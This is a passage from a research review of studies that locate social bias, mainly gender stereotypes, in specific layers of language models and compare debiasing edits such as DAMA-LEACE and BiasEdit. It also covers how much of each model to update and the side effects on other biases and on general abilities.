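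In Llama 3 8B, DAMA-LEACE edits nine layers, which don't include the two blocks that gave BiasEdit its best result in the same model. Both methods reduced bias substantially. In a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to, DAMA-LEACE reduced the accuracy gap between sentences that follow gender stereotypes and sentences that go against them from 36.8 points to 18.8. Edits to different blocks can therefore both work, but the studies measured bias differently, so their results don't show which location is better.

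More recent studies also link bias to different depths. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the neurons linked to bias were in layers 31 and 32, at the top of the model. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) ranked attention and feed-forward features in the 12-layer version of GPT-2 by how strongly they are linked to stereotypes. Among the top 200 of each type, attention features were most common in layer 0 and feed-forward features in layer 4. The last four layers had about 30% of each top 200, slightly less than the third expected from an even spread.

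Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, looked for connections between components that make models write more positively about "us" than about "them". In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and two versions of GPT-2, the most important connections were mainly in the middle and late layers. Connections run only from earlier layers to later ones, so later layers can receive more of them. If the researchers counted each connection at the layer where it ends, this alone would produce some of the pattern. The important connections also changed when they used a different comparison prompt or fine-tuned the models, even on the works of Shakespeare.

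Differences in method can therefore explain part of the disagreement. Restoring the numbers for a gender word tends to point to the layers that first process the word, while tracking the probabilities of "he" and "she" tends to point to the layers that prepare the output. These may be two stages of the same process. The tracing by Xu and colleagues fits this, since in GPT-2 medium the lower layers were important for the gender word and the upper layers for the token just before the stereotyped word.

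The studies also used different models, components and kinds of bias, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement each difference explains. A better test would locate one bias in one model with several methods, then make the same kind of edit in every layer. Testing newer models would also help, because researchers were still tracing bias in GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B in 2026.

### How much of the model to change

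Qin and colleagues varied the size of the update instead of its depth. They fine-tuned the whole model, the layer they had located, selected matrices in that layer, or selected rows or single weights within those matrices. Their gender error is

|p("he") − f_he| + |p("she") − f_she|,

where f_he and f_she are estimates of the real shares of men and women in the profession. Zero is ideal, so this measure asks a model to match the existing gender balance instead of treating the pronouns equally. The table also shows how often the model's first attempt at a programming problem was correct.

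| Part updated | CodeGen-2B, gender error | CodeGen-2B, problems solved | Stable-Code-3B, gender error | Stable-Code-3B, problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.716 | 20.7% | 0.541 | 26.9% |
| Whole model | 0.214 | 3.2% | 0.275 | 3.9% |
| One layer | 0.236 | 13.3% | 0.312 | 18.9% |
| Selected matrices | 0.248 | 14.5% | 0.203 | 22.1% |
| Selected rows | 0.368 | 21.1% | 0.361 | 25.7% |
| Selected weights | 0.357 | 18.5% | 0.334 | 26.6% |

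Updating the whole model nearly destroyed its ability to write code. The fine-tuning data included only 16 programming problems to preserve that ability, so overfitting is a likely cause. Updating one layer kept most of the reduction in gender error and did much less damage. But Qin and colleagues don't compare the located layer with any other layer, so these results support small updates but don't show that the last layers are the right place for them.

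Zhao and colleagues varied the number of layers they trained. On one emotion dataset, training the next five layers along with the chosen one made little difference, and training more than that lowered performance slightly. On another, adding layers lowered performance substantially. They used at most 1,000 training examples for these tasks, so overfitting could again be the cause.

Their method also beat fine-tuning the whole of Gemma 2 2B on the tweets, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 75.9 against 71.4. Most of this advantage came from two extra loss terms that balance the labels, not from the choice of layer. Training the chosen layer without those terms gave an F1 score of 67.6.

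Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) also compared depths in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*. They estimated a direction for each kind of bias in a model's internal numbers, then removed that direction either at the second-to-last layer or at each of the last five layers. Over 40 runs, the targeted stereotype score fell 14 times with removal at one layer and 17 times with removal at five. Changes with no systematic effect should lower the score about half the time, so neither version was reliable.

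### Side effects on other kinds of bias

The main aim of Chand and colleagues was to find out whether reducing one bias makes others worse. Besides the two methods above, they tested BiasEdit and a prompt that tells the model to avoid stereotypes. They applied all four methods to ten models, targeting gender, race, religion or profession, and measured all four biases after each of the 160 runs. Their main measure combines the stereotype score SS and the language modelling score LMS:

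ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50.

A score of 100 is ideal, but the score can rise even when a model loses language ability. With Xu and colleagues' figures for Llama 3 and gender, it rises from 53 to 81 while the language modelling score falls by more than 13 points.

The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of runs. The score for the other three biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of measurements. When race was the target, the average score fell by 1.70 points for race and by 3.20 points for profession.

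BiasEdit was the most successful of the four methods, lowering the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its runs, but its effects varied the most. Chand and colleagues count any decrease as a success, even one from 50% to 30%, which would create a bias in the opposite direction. Their experiment does not directly repeat the one by Xu and colleagues, because they edited the second-to-last layer of every model and used examples in which the stereotype is in a separate sentence.

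Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlap between the model's representations of gender, race, religion and profession. This is plausible, but the combined score can also fall because of general damage to language ability, without any increase in other stereotypes. Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations when another bias was the target, but this evidence is particularly uncertain because the benchmark has only 78 examples for religion, which gives its stereotype score a standard error of nearly six points.

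Prama and colleagues found a similar overlap between bias and general abilities. Disrupting the connections they had identified reduced the "us" and "them" bias more than disrupting random ones, but it also substantially worsened the models' grammar judgements, common-sense reasoning and prediction of ordinary text.

Debiasing can also remove gender information that a model needs, for example to continue "The king laughed because" with "he". Limisiewicz and colleagues measured how strongly Llama 3 8B's choice of pronoun depended on stereotypes and on factual gender. DAMA-LEACE reduced the dependence on stereotypes from 0.262 to 0.084, but it also reduced the dependence on factual gender from 0.333 to 0.157. A second version, designed to keep the directions that mainly represent factual gender, retained more of the dependence on factual gender (0.209) but also more of the dependence on stereotypes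 (0.140).
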